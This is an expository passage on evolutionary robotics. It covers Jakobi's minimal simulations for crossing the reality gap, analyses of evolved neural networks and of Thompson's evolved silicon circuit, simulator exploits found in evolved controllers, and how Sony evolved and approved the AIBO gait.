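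The 11-centimeter corridor was 2 centimeters narrower than any in the simulator. The Khepera is 5.8 centimeters across, so in the middle of that corridor it had 2.6 centimeters of clearance on each side, compared with 3.6 in the narrowest simulated one. The 18-centimeter corridor was at the center of the simulated range, and the 23-centimeter one was at its upper limit. A third of the successes therefore came from outside the range that evolution had covered. This is encouraging, but it extends the widths in which the controller is known to work by only 2 centimeters, and only at the narrow end.

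### A triangle and a square under disco lights

The second test used vision, which is much harder to simulate accurately. The Sussex gantry robot is a camera that hangs from a frame over an arena 150 centimeters long and 100 wide. The camera points down at a tilted mirror, which turns so that the camera sees what a small wheeled robot in the same place would see. The controller sends left and right wheel speeds as if it were driving that robot, and a computer converts them into movements of the frame.

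Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already evolved controllers directly on this machine in 1994. They stuck a white paper triangle and a white near-square, each 20 centimeters wide, on one black wall, and the robot had to approach the triangle. Evolution took about 36 hours. The controllers succeeded about 80 percent of the time in suitable lighting, but failed if someone opened the blinds. The group then hung lamps that switched on and off at different rates, which they called disco lights, and the controllers failed completely under them.

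Jakobi didn't try to model the lights. He found that a few facts almost always held even under them. On a scale from 0 to 15, a pixel aimed at a black wall returned a value from 0 to 13, and one aimed at either white shape returned 14 or 15. One aimed at the floor or ceiling could return any value. He put the ranges for the walls and shapes in the base set, along with the robot's response to motor commands, and treated the rest as implementation aspects.

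At the start of each trial, the program chose one of three ways to produce values within these ranges. The values could change over time, change only when the robot turned, or stay the same throughout. A controller that scored well under all three could rely on the difference between black and white but not on any particular pattern of flicker. Values for the floor and ceiling varied across the whole scale, so controllers had to ignore them.

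The machine's mirror was slightly warped, its rollers slid instead of rolling, and its drive belts were loose. Jakobi covered these faults by varying the base set. In each trial he shifted the camera's vertical angle by 1 to 8 degrees and its horizontal angle by up to 3 degrees, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 centimeters, and changed how sluggishly the robot responded to commands. He didn't have to measure the warp in the mirror, as long as the real machine behaved like some simulated version within these ranges.

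After almost 6,000 generations, which took about 12 hours and simulated more than three years of trials, evolution produced a controller with a simple strategy. The robot turns clockwise in a tight circle, and turns faster while the square is in view. When the triangle appears, the robot heads straight for it and corrects its course on the way.

Jakobi tested this controller 200 times on the real gantry under full disco lighting. He cycled through the four starting positions used in the simulator and counted a trial as a success if the robot finished in a small rectangle in front of the triangle. With the triangle on the right, it succeeded in 98 of 100 trials. In one failure, Jakobi's body blocked the lights while he was polishing the rails. In the other, the robot drove into a wall, and he couldn't tell whether noise, a mechanical fault or a software error was to blame.

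With the triangle on the left, the robot succeeded in 97 of 100 trials. All three failures came from the starting position farthest from the triangle, where the robot failed to lock on to the triangle during its first turn. Twice it found the triangle on the second turn and was on its way when time ran out, and once it missed again. Jakobi believes it would almost certainly have arrived in all three cases if he had allowed more time.

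The robot ran 25 trials from each position with the triangle on the left, so its 3 failures from that one position amount to a 12 percent failure rate. The 97 percent average doesn't show this. Jakobi also had to watch the whole test and restart it several times when the motors seized or the software crashed. His figures measure how well the controller performed while the equipment was working, so they overstate how reliable the complete machine was.

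### What sixty successes support

The rule of thumb for a perfect record follows from the chance of 60 successes in a row, which is (1 − *p*)^60 if a controller fails each trial with probability *p*. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 4.9 percent, and smaller when *p* is higher. So the T-maze result supports, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 4.9 percent. For the 20 trials in the narrowest corridor, the only ones outside the simulated widths, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent.

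The gantry robot failed 5 of 200 trials, or 2.5 percent. The corresponding upper bound is about 5.2 percent. The Khepera's bound is nearly the same, even though it had no failures, because it ran less than a third as many trials. A bound of 1 percent would require 299 trials without a failure.

These bounds apply only to the conditions Jakobi sampled, in the proportions he sampled them. The T-maze trials used three corridor widths and two light positions, with one robot in one laboratory. If half of the gantry trials had begun at the difficult starting position with the triangle on the left, the failure rate would probably have been higher. The bounds also apply to only one controller per task. Jakobi called both networks typical, but he gave no real-world counts for the other networks that evolution produced.

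The two tests also don't isolate the effect of random variation, because Jakobi did not evolve controllers in the same simulators without it and compare them on the real robots. The gantry controller was much better than those that Harvey and his colleagues had evolved on the machine itself, but it also had a different kind of network and years of simulated trials. The variation was probably essential under the disco lights, since a controller tuned to one pattern of brightness would have had little chance there. It is harder to say how much of the variation was necessary in the T-maze.

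A later experiment made such a comparison, though only in simulation. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton evolved controllers for a four-legged robot that had to climb over a wall. In some runs, the program made small random changes to the strengths of the network's connections each time it built a controller from its code. Stanton then tested the controllers on ground whose friction varied from trial to trial, which none had met during evolution. Controllers evolved without the random changes did significantly worse there than on normal ground, while those evolved with them did about as well on both. On the variable ground, a randomly chosen result from the group evolved with random changes was better than one from the other group about 76 percent of the time.

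This supports the idea that random variation makes controllers robust, even to kinds of change they haven't met. However, changing the friction only stood in for a reality gap, and Stanton notes that the experiment doesn't show that such controllers ignore a simulator's implementation aspects.

### Eight legs and the cost of simulation

In 1996 Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff questioned whether evolution could produce controllers for complex robots. They considered evolution on physical robots too slow, citing a Khepera that took 65 hours to learn to move around without collisions, at 39 minutes for each of 100 generations. They also doubted that simulators would help. According to Jakobi, they argued that if controllers transfer only from carefully validated simulators, more complex robots and behaviors will need more complex simulators. These would eventually run so slowly that they lost their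 speed advantage, or take more time to design than they saved.

Jakobi replies that how demanding a simulator is depends on the complexity of the base set, which can stay small even when the robot or the behavior is complex. His example is a larger maze with many junctions, where a series of lights indicates which way to turn at each one. This task would be much harder than the T-maze, but the simulator would still need to model little more than a straight corridor. Evolution might not solve the task, so the example answers the complaint about simulators but doesn't show that such behaviors can be evolved.

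A walking robot is a better test because its physics is complicated. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi evolved controllers for a robot about 30 centimeters long with eight legs and sixteen motors. The robot had to walk forward, turn away from objects its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything that touched its bumpers or whiskers. A full simulator would have to model what happens when two legs collide, when the robot's belly drags on the floor, or when some legs push forward and others backward.

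None of this happens when the robot walks properly, so Jakobi left it out. His simulator reduces the robot's movement to two numbers, the speeds of its left and right sides. It calculates each side's speed by multiplying the distance each leg moves by how low the leg is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the results. Suppose two legs rated 0.8 for lowness each push the body forward by 0.1 units, while the other two, rated 0.2, swing the same distance in the opposite direction. The side moves forward by (2 × 0.1 × 0.8) − (2 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.12 units.

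This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air can't slow the robot down, but it rewards the right behavior. If the two swinging legs lift all the way to 0, the side moves 0.16 units instead of 0.12, so evolution favors controllers that keep those legs well clear of the floor. Small penalties for losing balance or dragging the belly rule out most other ways to exploit the model. The model is roughly correct for the leg movements of a top-scoring controller, so it doesn't matter that it is badly wrong for a controller that stumbles.

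On almost every run, evolution found good controllers after around 3,500 generations, or 14 hours of computing. Jakobi reports that they made the real robot walk around satisfactorily, turn away from objects on either side and back off when it bumped into something. He does not give the number of trials. He explains that the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions, so he could offer only a "bald statement of fact" and the patterns of the motor signals.

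The result answers part of Matarić and Cliff's objection by showing that a simple, fast simulator can produce a working controller for a robot with sixteen motors. It is weaker evidence for the envelope-of-noise hypothesis, because Jakobi varied only the order in which the four situations arose, and the success came from choosing what to model and what to reward. He judged that a controller could exploit nothing else in the sensor model, and that ordinary walking would tolerate the errors in the movement model.

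### What the method asks of the designer

Choosing the base set is therefore the hardest part of the method, and no procedure guarantees that the choice is right. If the designer leaves out something the task needs, evolution can't produce a controller that does the task. If the designer wrongly believes that a detail is accurate and leaves it fixed, controllers may evolve to rely on it. Jakobi admits that for many robots and behaviors the method may be of no use, because nobody can tell beforehand which physical effects will matter, or because those effects are as hard to model as everything else. Walking on a flat floor was a favorable case because a robot that walks well there avoids complicated contact, which a robot pushing through tall grass can't do.

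Designers can easily overlook correlations between sensor errors. Most simulators add a separate random error to each sensor, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, recorded two real light sensors an inch apart and found that their errors often rose and fell together. The correlation was 5 percent with a 75-watt bulb one foot away, 85 percent with the bulb two feet away, and reached 98 percent in a dim room. A controller that steers by the difference between two sensors is largely unaffected by an error they share, but separate errors can turn it the wrong way.

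Meeden then evolved Khepera controllers in simulation to face a light, using either separate sensor errors or a mixture of separate and shared ones. Both groups performed much worse when transferred to the real robot, and the difference between them was not statistically significant at that point. After further evolution on the real robot, the controllers that had started with the mixture did better, with a fitness of 0.795 against 0.763 at the lower of two noise levels. The gain is small, but correlation between sensors is the kind of property that a designer following Jakobi's recipe would have to vary from trial to trial, and a designer who had not made Meeden's measurements might not think of it.

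Adding more variation to be safe can keep evolution from producing a reliable controller. When Jakobi first built the gantry simulator, he used the same kind of network and evolutionary procedure as Harvey and his colleagues so that he could compare the results directly. Repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller. He concluded that those networks couldn't cope with so much uncertainty, and replaced them with a kind that could grow during evolution. He could have narrowed the ranges instead, but with less assurance that they still covered the real robot. Failed runs are noticed before anyone puts the controller on a robot, whereas ranges that are too narrow may produce excellent scores in the simulator and be discovered only when the real robot fails.

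Minimal simulations also limit what evolution can discover. On a physical robot, evolution can use any helpful effect, including ones nobody has noticed, but in a minimal simulation it can use only those the designer put in. Jakobi accepts this limit and sees an advantage in it, because a controller that depends on an unnoticed peculiarity of one laboratory is likely to fail in another.

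## Evolved networks and circuits: finding out how they worked

Sixty correct turns in a T-maze are good evidence that Jakobi's network worked, but they don't show how it chose a side. In the 1990s a few researchers tried to explain evolved controllers as well as test them. They switched off parts of a controller and recorded the rest while it ran.

### Two robots that find the middle of a room

In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) analyzed two networks they had evolved in a simulator at Sussex. The simulated robot was a wheeled cylinder with whiskers, bumpers and two light sensors, each equivalent to one camera pixel. It moved in a round arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling, and its fitness rose with the time it spent near the center. The researchers tested each controller eight times from random starting positions and counted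 only its lowest score.

The researchers chose the best controller from each of two separate populations and called them C1 (15 units) and C2 (16 units). Both drove the robot to the center and kept it there.

C1's wiring diagram didn't make clear how it worked. Cliff and his colleagues first crossed out whatever couldn't matter, such as a unit with no outgoing connections. They then recorded every unit during a run and crossed out those that stayed inactive or served only the whiskers and bumpers, leaving 11 units. Random noise inside the network still hid the pattern, so they switched it off, which a biologist can't do with an animal's nervous system. The robot still reached the center, and its path now had three distinct parts: a tight turn, a wider turn the other way, and a spin on the spot.

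Unit 2 switched the robot between approaching and spinning. While the robot's view is bright, unit 2 blocks unit 12. The tight turn eventually points the robot at the dark wall, unit 2 becomes inactive, and unit 12 briefly becomes active and starts units 13 and 14. The robot turns back the other way, its view brightens, and unit 2 blocks unit 12 again. Unit 14 then stops, but unit 13 stays active through a connection to itself, and the robot follows a wide curve to the center. From there it sees more of the dark walls, so unit 12 becomes active again and the robot spins.

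The original design assigned unit 2 to a touch sensor, but in the evolved network it served a different purpose and was the most important unit. A reader who relied on the labels would have ignored it.

C2 behaves much like C1 but works differently. Its light sensors point 60 degrees to either side, compared with 6 degrees in C1, and it drives the robot backward. It steers by the right sensor alone, because the left one feeds a unit that never receives enough input to affect anything. Covering the left sensor should therefore not change the robot's behavior, which would be hard to guess from watching it.

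The analysis also revealed a limit that both controllers share. They recognize the center by its brightness, which depends on the ratio of wall height to floor width, and they had evolved in only one arena. Cliff and colleagues concluded that the controllers depended on that ratio and began work on varying the arena from test to test. Runs in the original arena could not have revealed this dependence, though an experimenter who thought to try a wider arena could have found it.

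The evidence for these explanations has gaps. The researchers removed units from the diagram but reported no scores for a robot running on the trimmed network. Their explanation of C1 also fits best when there is no noise. Noise can switch unit 13 on or off by chance, so the robot may alternate between its two turns several times on the way.

### Walking as a path through state space

Tracing connections is difficult in a network where each unit affects its own later input. Randall Beer and John Gallagher, who had worked on evolved walking controllers since 1992, used the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's present state determines what it does next.

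A swinging leg's state consists of its angle and its speed. On a graph with one axis for each, every possible state is a point, and a movement is a path. The set of all points is the state space. A network's state space has one axis for each neuron, so all but the smallest networks have too many axes to draw.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system settles into from anywhere nearby. A pendulum hanging still is at an attractor with only one point, called a fixed point. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the system goes around repeatedly, and *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, uses it to describe walking. If the loop is unstable, a slight stumble grows. If it is stable, nearby paths lead back to it, so a robot that stumbles slightly returns to its normal gait without any instruction to recover.

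In Beer and Gallagher's networks, the state *y* of neuron *i* changes according to

τᵢ d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ σ(*y*ⱼ + θⱼ) + *s*ᵢ*I*ᵢ

The time constant τ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The sum adds the outputs of the other neurons, each multiplied by the strength *w* of its connection, and the last term is the input from a sensor. The function σ turns a state, shifted by a fixed bias θ, into an output between 0 and 1.

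Suppose a single neuron has no sensor, a time constant of 1, a bias of −5 and a connection of strength 10 to itself. The equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 10σ(*y* − 5), and the state stops changing at about 0.07, 5 and 9.93. The state moves away from 5 on either side, so 5 is a tipping point between attractors at 0.07 and 9.93. If a disturbance pushes the state from 0.07 to 4, it returns to 0.07, but if the push takes it to 6, it goes on to 9.93. An experimenter who tried only small pushes would report that the neuron always recovers, while the equation shows that it recovers only from pushes that leave the state below 5.

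In *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents Integrating Vision, Locomotion*, Gallagher and Beer studied a simulated walker with one leg and 22 neurons. The walker had to position itself under falling square objects, which it detected with 15 distance sensors that fanned out upward.

They removed neurons selectively and found that the leg's rhythm came mainly from two motor neurons and the sensors that measured the leg's angle. The two neurons have two fixed points, one for each direction of swing. When the leg nears the end of a swing, the signal from the angle sensors moves the neurons from one fixed point to the other, and the leg reverses. In the middle of a swing, where both fixed points exist, the neurons stay at whichever one they have reached.

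This explanation predicts that if someone held the leg still in mid-swing, the neurons would settle and the rhythm would stop, because this part of the network can't produce a rhythm by itself. It also predicts that a push carrying the leg to the end of its swing early would make it turn back early, after which the normal rhythm should resume. Gallagher and Beer don't report testing either prediction. The example also fits the framework in Beer's *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995), which treats a robot and its environment as two connected systems, because the rhythm depends on the neurons and the leg affecting each other.

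The analysis explained why the walker sometimes waited a long time before moving or paused between steps, which had puzzled the researchers. Only the central sensor and two pairs of the walker's 15 sensors had any effect, so the walker could not detect an object between the working sensors until it fell into view of the outermost one. Given the sensors' geometry, an object 50 units to one side would come into view less than 200 units above the walker. Objects fell at one unit per time step in every trial, so the walker had time to reach them. If they fell twice as fast, it would have half the time, and the original trials did not test whether that was enough.

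Wider testing also revealed differences between the walkers, without any analysis of neurons. During evolution, a walker's error was its average squared miss distance over six starting positions of the object. Gallagher and Beer then ran 2,000 trials with random starting positions. The walker with the second-lowest error on the original six, 1.65, had an error of 33.42 on the random trials. Another had a much higher error on the original six, 12.73, but its error of 6.87 on the random trials was the lowest of the top three.

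In a related experiment, the robot lost its sight as soon as it began to move and had to remember where the object was. One controller was more accurate than the other on the six training positions but less accurate on random ones, because it had in effect memorized a few places to go and couldn't stop accurately between them. Testing random positions was enough to reveal this fault, but it couldn't show how either network stored a location, which Gallagher and Beer left open.

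### A circuit that depended on its patch of silicon

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson, who also worked at Sussex, evolved a controller-sized electronic circuit without a simulator. He used a chip made of small cells that a computer can reconnect at will. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other, using 100 cells and no clock. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long, so many people thought the task impossible. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

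Thompson traced every path that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random, held each at a constant value, and kept it that way if the score didn't fall. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

Some of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output. When Thompson held one of them constant, the circuit worked very badly, although no other cell used its result. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetically. The wiring diagram was complete and correct but did not fully explain how the circuit worked.

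The removal procedure also had a weakness. Holding certain cells constant individually lowered the score by too little to measure, but holding them all constant together had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch occasional spikes. Anyone who removes parts one at a time can discard many small contributions that matter together.

During evolution the chip's temperature had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 43.0°C, which Thompson reached with a 60-watt light bulb, its output for the faster tone was unsteady. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, its output for the slower tone was unsteady. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score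 in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

The circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found a larger failure with another circuit on a modern chip. They evolved the circuit to produce pulses at a set rate and copied it to three other chips of the same model. It gave no output on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6 percent of each other. The chips were therefore fairly similar, and the evolved circuit depended on the small differences between them.

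As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. Whitley and colleagues report that he later built equipment to expose evolving circuits to a range of conditions. The idea resembles Jakobi's variation between trials, applied to hardware.

He and a colleague also went back to the original circuit to find out how it measured time. They found that its feedback loops all become still within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping again, the circuit responds correctly to how long it was high. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. They suspected a slow change in electrical charge somewhere in the chip, but couldn't identify it.

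Some circuits with feedback work normally for a long time and then change their behavior without any outside cause. Five-second fitness tests could not have ruled this out, but even this partial explanation showed that it is very unlikely here. The circuit returns to the same stable state whenever the input goes high, so small internal changes cannot build up from one cycle to the next.

### High scores for the wrong behavior

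Inspection has also exposed controllers that scored well without doing the job. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from other researchers. In one, Robert Feldt was evolving a program to stop landing aircraft with a cable without putting too much force on the plane or the pilot. Evolution almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

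Feldt found this suspicious because engineers' designs did less well. He found no error in the evolutionary program, so he checked the simulator. The evolved programs braked so hard that the force became too large a number for the computer to store. The simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, so the programs got the score for gentle braking.

This can happen even when the simulator has no errors. Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over the ground. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which moved them quickly for the length of a trial. Sims wanted walking but had scored only speed, so he then gave each creature time to collapse before scoring began.

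More trials under the same conditions would have confirmed the high scores of both the falling creatures and Feldt's braking programs. Researchers could spot the creatures' exploit by watching them fall, but to find the braking exploit, someone had to doubt a good result and examine the calculation behind it. Exploits are easier to notice when they produce absurd behavior or an incredible score. If Feldt's programs had overflowed the calculation for only one weight of aircraft, the average score might have looked good but plausible.

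### How much depended on small networks

These analyses succeeded on controllers with at most a few dozen working parts. Cliff and colleagues could redraw a whole network on one page and follow each unit through a run. Gallagher and Beer could trace the walker's rhythm mostly to two neurons, whose joint state can be plotted in two dimensions. The number of controllers is less of an obstacle than their size. Gallagher's *Evolution and analysis of mixed mode neural networks for walking* summarizes analyses of nearly 400 networks, each of which controlled a single leg.

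Thompson's small effects show why size matters. To be sure of finding every group of his 32 cells that mattered only together, he would have had to test about 4.3 billion combinations, which would take some 680 years at five seconds each. Researchers avoid such a search by guessing which parts belong together, which is easier when a network has recognizable pieces. Cliff and colleagues found clearly identifiable structure in almost none of the networks they analyzed, and learned policies now have millions of connections or more.

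A system with few parts can also be hard to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved oscillator circuits and found it difficult to work out how they operated, even when the circuits worked as intended.

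## Sony's AIBO: an evolved gait that passed product testing

A company can sell an evolved controller without tracing how each part of it works. AIBO, the dog-like robot that Sony launched in 1999, walked with an artificially evolved gait, which Sony's quality assurance department approved for the consumer model. Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005) evolved the gait on the robots themselves, without a simulator, and describe the process in *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*.

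Sony had practical reasons to automate this work. Each new prototype differed slightly from the last and needed its gaits retuned, and programmers couldn't start on higher-level behaviors until the robot could walk. The researchers also doubted that a simulator would always be accurate enough, particularly for motors and flexible parts.

### A robot that scores its own walking

Sony's engineers had already written a walking program, the locomotion module, and used evolution to choose its settings. The program moves each foot around a repeating path calculated from sines and cosines, and sets a new target angle for each leg joint every 8 milliseconds. A gait is a list of 61 numbers for this program, such as how high the feet lift and how long a swing lasts. On the first robot, a prototype called OPEN-R, the researchers fixed some of the numbers and tied others together, leaving 20 for evolution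 to set.

The robot's speed, direction and balance are emergent, because they depend on how the feet meet the floor and none of the 20 numbers specifies them. But an engineer had decided beforehand that the legs would swing in a regular cycle, which left much less for evolution to determine than in the neural networks at Sussex.

The robot walked in a pen with a strip of colored cloth at the center of each end wall. In each trial it went through the same steps:

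1. It turned until its camera had the strip in the center of the image for two seconds.
2. It measured its distance from the strip with a sensor on its head, after crawling closer if it was more than 80 centimeters away.
3. It walked toward the strip with the gait under test for seven seconds, or until it came within 20 centimeters of a wall.
4. It turned its head to find the strip again and measured the remaining distance and the angle between the strip and its own forward direction.

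The score was speed multiplied by straightness. A robot that gets 50 centimeters closer to the strip in five seconds has a speed of 600 centimeters per minute. It scores 600 if it ends up facing the strip, which gives a straightness of 1, and 300 if it veers enough to reduce its straightness to 0.5. The formula adjusts for the remaining distance because the same error in heading produces a larger angle close to the strip. A robot that fell, or turned too far to find the strip, scored zero. After a fall, it got up by itself using a routine that the engineers had written by hand.

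In most earlier work on physical robots, an experimenter measured how far the robot walked and typed in the result. An exception was Brooks's Genghis, which once learned a gait using a wheel attached to its rear to measure its progress. AIBO's method needed no extra equipment on the robot except power and data cables, so evolution could run for a day at a time with little human help.

### Keeping lucky scores out

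Evolving gaits on the real robot avoids simulator errors, but the robot still has to measure its own performance, and selection also favors gaits that score well because of measurement errors. Hornby and colleagues found that the same gait could score quite differently from one trial to the next, so they ran every gait three times and averaged the scores.

Averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose thirty gaits are equally good and the scores of single trials vary with a standard deviation of 100. The averages of three trials then vary with a standard deviation of about 58, and the highest of the thirty averages will typically be almost 120 points above the gait's true score, so evolution would favor that gait even though it is no better than the others.

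The way Sony's program replaced gaits made this worse. It kept a population of thirty gaits. Half the time, it compared two and replaced the worse one with a slightly altered copy of the better one. Otherwise it compared three and replaced the worst with a combination of the other two. A gait could disappear only by losing a comparison, so one with an undeserved top score would stay indefinitely and pass its parameters to many descendants. This happened in early experiments, for example after the distance sensor gave a bad reading.

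As a remedy, the researchers counted how often each gait served as a parent. After the fourth time, the robot tested the gait again and the count went back to zero. Only a retest could lower the best score in the population. This safeguard requires few extra trials because the robot retests only the gaits that are influencing the search.

Retesting can't correct an error that affects every gait. After lining up with the strip, the prototype took a second to switch to the gait under test, and it often turned slightly while switching. A gait that then ran perfectly straight could still score poorly for straightness. Near the end of one run, this error meant that the differences between the top gaits' scores were mostly due to luck, and the population stopped improving.

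### Fast gaits that did not carry over

Evolution produced better gaits on the prototype than the engineers did. They had built two usable gaits by hand, both variants of a crawl. Their pace, in which legs on the same side move together, sometimes carried the robot backward. They also tried a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, but never got it to work.

| Robot | Gait | How the researchers obtained it | Speed (cm per minute) |
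|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-R prototype | Crawl | By hand | 500 |
| OPEN-R prototype | Fast crawl | By hand | 600 |
| OPEN-R prototype | Trot | Evolution | 650 |
| OPEN-R prototype | Pace | Evolution | 1,020 |
| ERS-110 (first consumer AIBO) | Trot | Evolution on rough ground | 900 |

Evolving the pace took 330 evaluations of about two minutes each, or roughly 11 hours. The search was short partly because the locomotion module left only 20 numbers to find, and partly because the engineers chose the starting range for each number from their experience with hand-built gaits. They also discarded any random starting gait that made the robot fall. For the pace, they generated 84 gaits to get 30 that kept the robot upright.

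However, the same gait parameters often produced quite different walking on another robot of the same type or on another surface, which was a serious fault in a product. Thompson's evolved circuit had failed in a similar way when he moved it to a different chip. Sony's researchers suspected that the pen's fairly smooth carpet was the cause, because trials on it didn't penalize a gait that barely lifted the feet. They also pointed out that differences in manufacture and calibration between robots have much the same effect as a change of environment. The locomotion module couldn't compensate for either, because it didn't use sensor readings to adjust the gait.

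### Six plastic rods

For the ERS-110, the researchers made the terrain more difficult by laying plastic rods on the carpet, across the robot's path. They reasoned that a gait evolved in one environment should also work in easier ones, but not necessarily in harder ones.

The researchers had to experiment with the number and placement of the rods. With too many, the robot kept stepping on top of them and turning, so good gaits scored poorly for straightness. If there were too few, or they were in the wrong places, the robot hardly touched them and they had no effect on evolution. The researchers settled on six, arranged so that the front and rear legs each had to cross at least two in a typical trial.

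They then ran evolution three times on the carpet with rods and three times on the plain carpet. Each run had 500 evaluations and took about 25 hours, for a total of about 150 hours of walking and 9,000 trials. Early gaits on both carpets mostly dragged the robot's feet. On the carpet with rods, a low foot caught and the robot fell, so by the end of each run the surviving gaits stepped high enough to clear the rods. The plain carpet created no such pressure to lift the feet.

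This time evolution could also choose the order of the steps. One new parameter set the delay between the front and hind legs as a fraction of the cycle, which is 0.5 in a trot and 0.75 in a crawl. In the best set of values that Hornby and colleagues list for the ERS-110, the delay is 0.67, between a trot and a crawl. With those values, the robot lifts its front feet 36.5 millimeters and its rear feet 44.1. The starting range for both was 25 to 45.

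Finally, the researchers tested the best gait from each kind of carpet on four surfaces, using three ERS-110s. On average across the three robots, the gait from the carpet with rods was faster on all four surfaces.

The result fits the explanation, since a robot that lifts its feet higher should catch them less often on any uneven floor. But it is limited evidence for the general method, because the final test compared only two gaits. Evolution is random, and one of its six runs may have found an unusually good gait by chance. Such a gait would win on all four surfaces, so the four wins aren't independent confirmations of the method.

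A gait can be faster on every surface and still be more sensitive to changes in surface. For example, a gait that slows from 800 to 500 centimeters per minute on a rough floor is still faster than one that slows from 450 to 400, but it loses a much larger share of its speed. Averages over three robots also can't show how much the robots differed from one another, which was half of the original problem.

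Evolving a gait on difficult ground differs from Jakobi's remedy, which was to vary his simulators randomly between trials. The six rods were there in every trial, so a gait could in principle have come to depend on them, as one of the Sussex light seekers came to depend on extra noise. Testing on other surfaces was therefore essential, even if a gait evolved in a harder environment might be expected to work in easier ones.

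### What Sony approved

To get the gait that Sony sold, the researchers took one of the better gaits, made a new population by adding small random changes to its parameters, and ran evolution again on the rough surface. This search covered only a small part of the possible gaits. It produced a trot of 900 centimeters per minute, much faster than anything from the earlier runs on the ERS-110. The quality assurance department judged the trot robust enough for the consumer model.

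In their entry for a prize for evolved designs that compete with human work, Hornby and colleagues write that the gait "passed the tests" of that department, and that Sony had sold more than 10,000 of the robots. Neither the paper nor the entry describes the tests, including how many robots the department used, on which floors, for how long, or how many falls it would have accepted. The comparison on four surfaces doesn't fill this gap, because it used gaits from before the second search.

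Three robots would in any case have been a small sample for a product. By the calculation used for Jakobi's trials, success on all three rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only faults that affect more than about 63 percent of robots. Lowering that figure to 5 percent takes 59 robots without a failure. A manufacturer that knows how much its motors and joints vary can draw stronger conclusions from the same number of robots, and Sony may well have tested more robots than the researchers did. The approval is still meaningful evidence because a department responsible for judging products accepted the gait, but nobody outside Sony can calculate a failure rate from it.

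The evolutionary trials covered a narrow range of conditions. Each began no more than 80 centimeters from the strip and ended 20 centimeters from it, so the robot walked at most about 60 centimeters, always straight ahead. At 900 centimeters per minute, that takes four seconds. An owner's robot would walk for much longer and would have to turn, and a slight drift that hardly matters over 60 centimeters could take it well off course across a living room.

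### Why approval was feasible

As emergent controllers go, AIBO's gait was relatively easy to approve. Evolution was finished, and the approved gait was a fixed list of numbers that produced the same repeating cycle of joint targets for a given command, regardless of camera input. A tester could watch the whole commanded movement in a second or two, and then only had to vary things outside the program, such as the robot, the floor and the battery charge. A controller that responds to camera images changes its joint targets with the surroundings, so testers have far more cases to try.

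The numbers also had physical meanings, so an engineer could compare how high the rear feet lifted with the height of a rug's edge and predict whether they would catch on it. Nobody could do this with the connection strengths in an evolved neural network. An engineer couldn't tell from the numbers whether the robot would slip on a polished floor, but could use them to decide which floors to test.

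The consequences of failure were mild as well. The robot was about 25 centimeters long, and its top speed with this gait was 15 centimeters per second, about a ninth of a person's walking pace. A fall would probably do no more than damage the robot or disappoint its owner. It was an entertainment product, so no task depended on it reaching a destination. A quality department could reasonably accept a gait that failed now and then in this robot, but not in a machine that carried loads past people.

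### Roomba's test floor

iRobot faced a similar decision with Roomba, the vacuum cleaner it launched in September 2002. Its controller was behavior-based and written by hand. AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of artificial intelligence, notes that it ran with only 512 bytes of working memory, and that the most intelligent thing it did was avoid falling down stairs.

Joe Jones, one of the Roomba's inventors, explains its core as two behaviors. Cruise always tells the motors to drive forward. Escape acts only when the bumper touches something, and turns the robot away from the side that was hit. If both send commands at once, a piece of code called an arbiter gives Escape priority. Jones writes in *Don't Fear the Robot* that the robot wanders at random and, given enough time, covers the whole floor, though neither behavior refers to coverage. The finished product had further behaviors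 for efficiency. Giving Escape priority also avoids a weakness of Brooks's Allen, in which higher layers could switch off collision avoidance.

iRobot's engineers built a test floor with sections of wood, tile and various carpets to check that Roomba worked on each and could cross from one to another. Like Sony's researchers, they mainly varied the floor. Jones gives no counts of runs or failures, so his account doesn't show how reliable the robot was.

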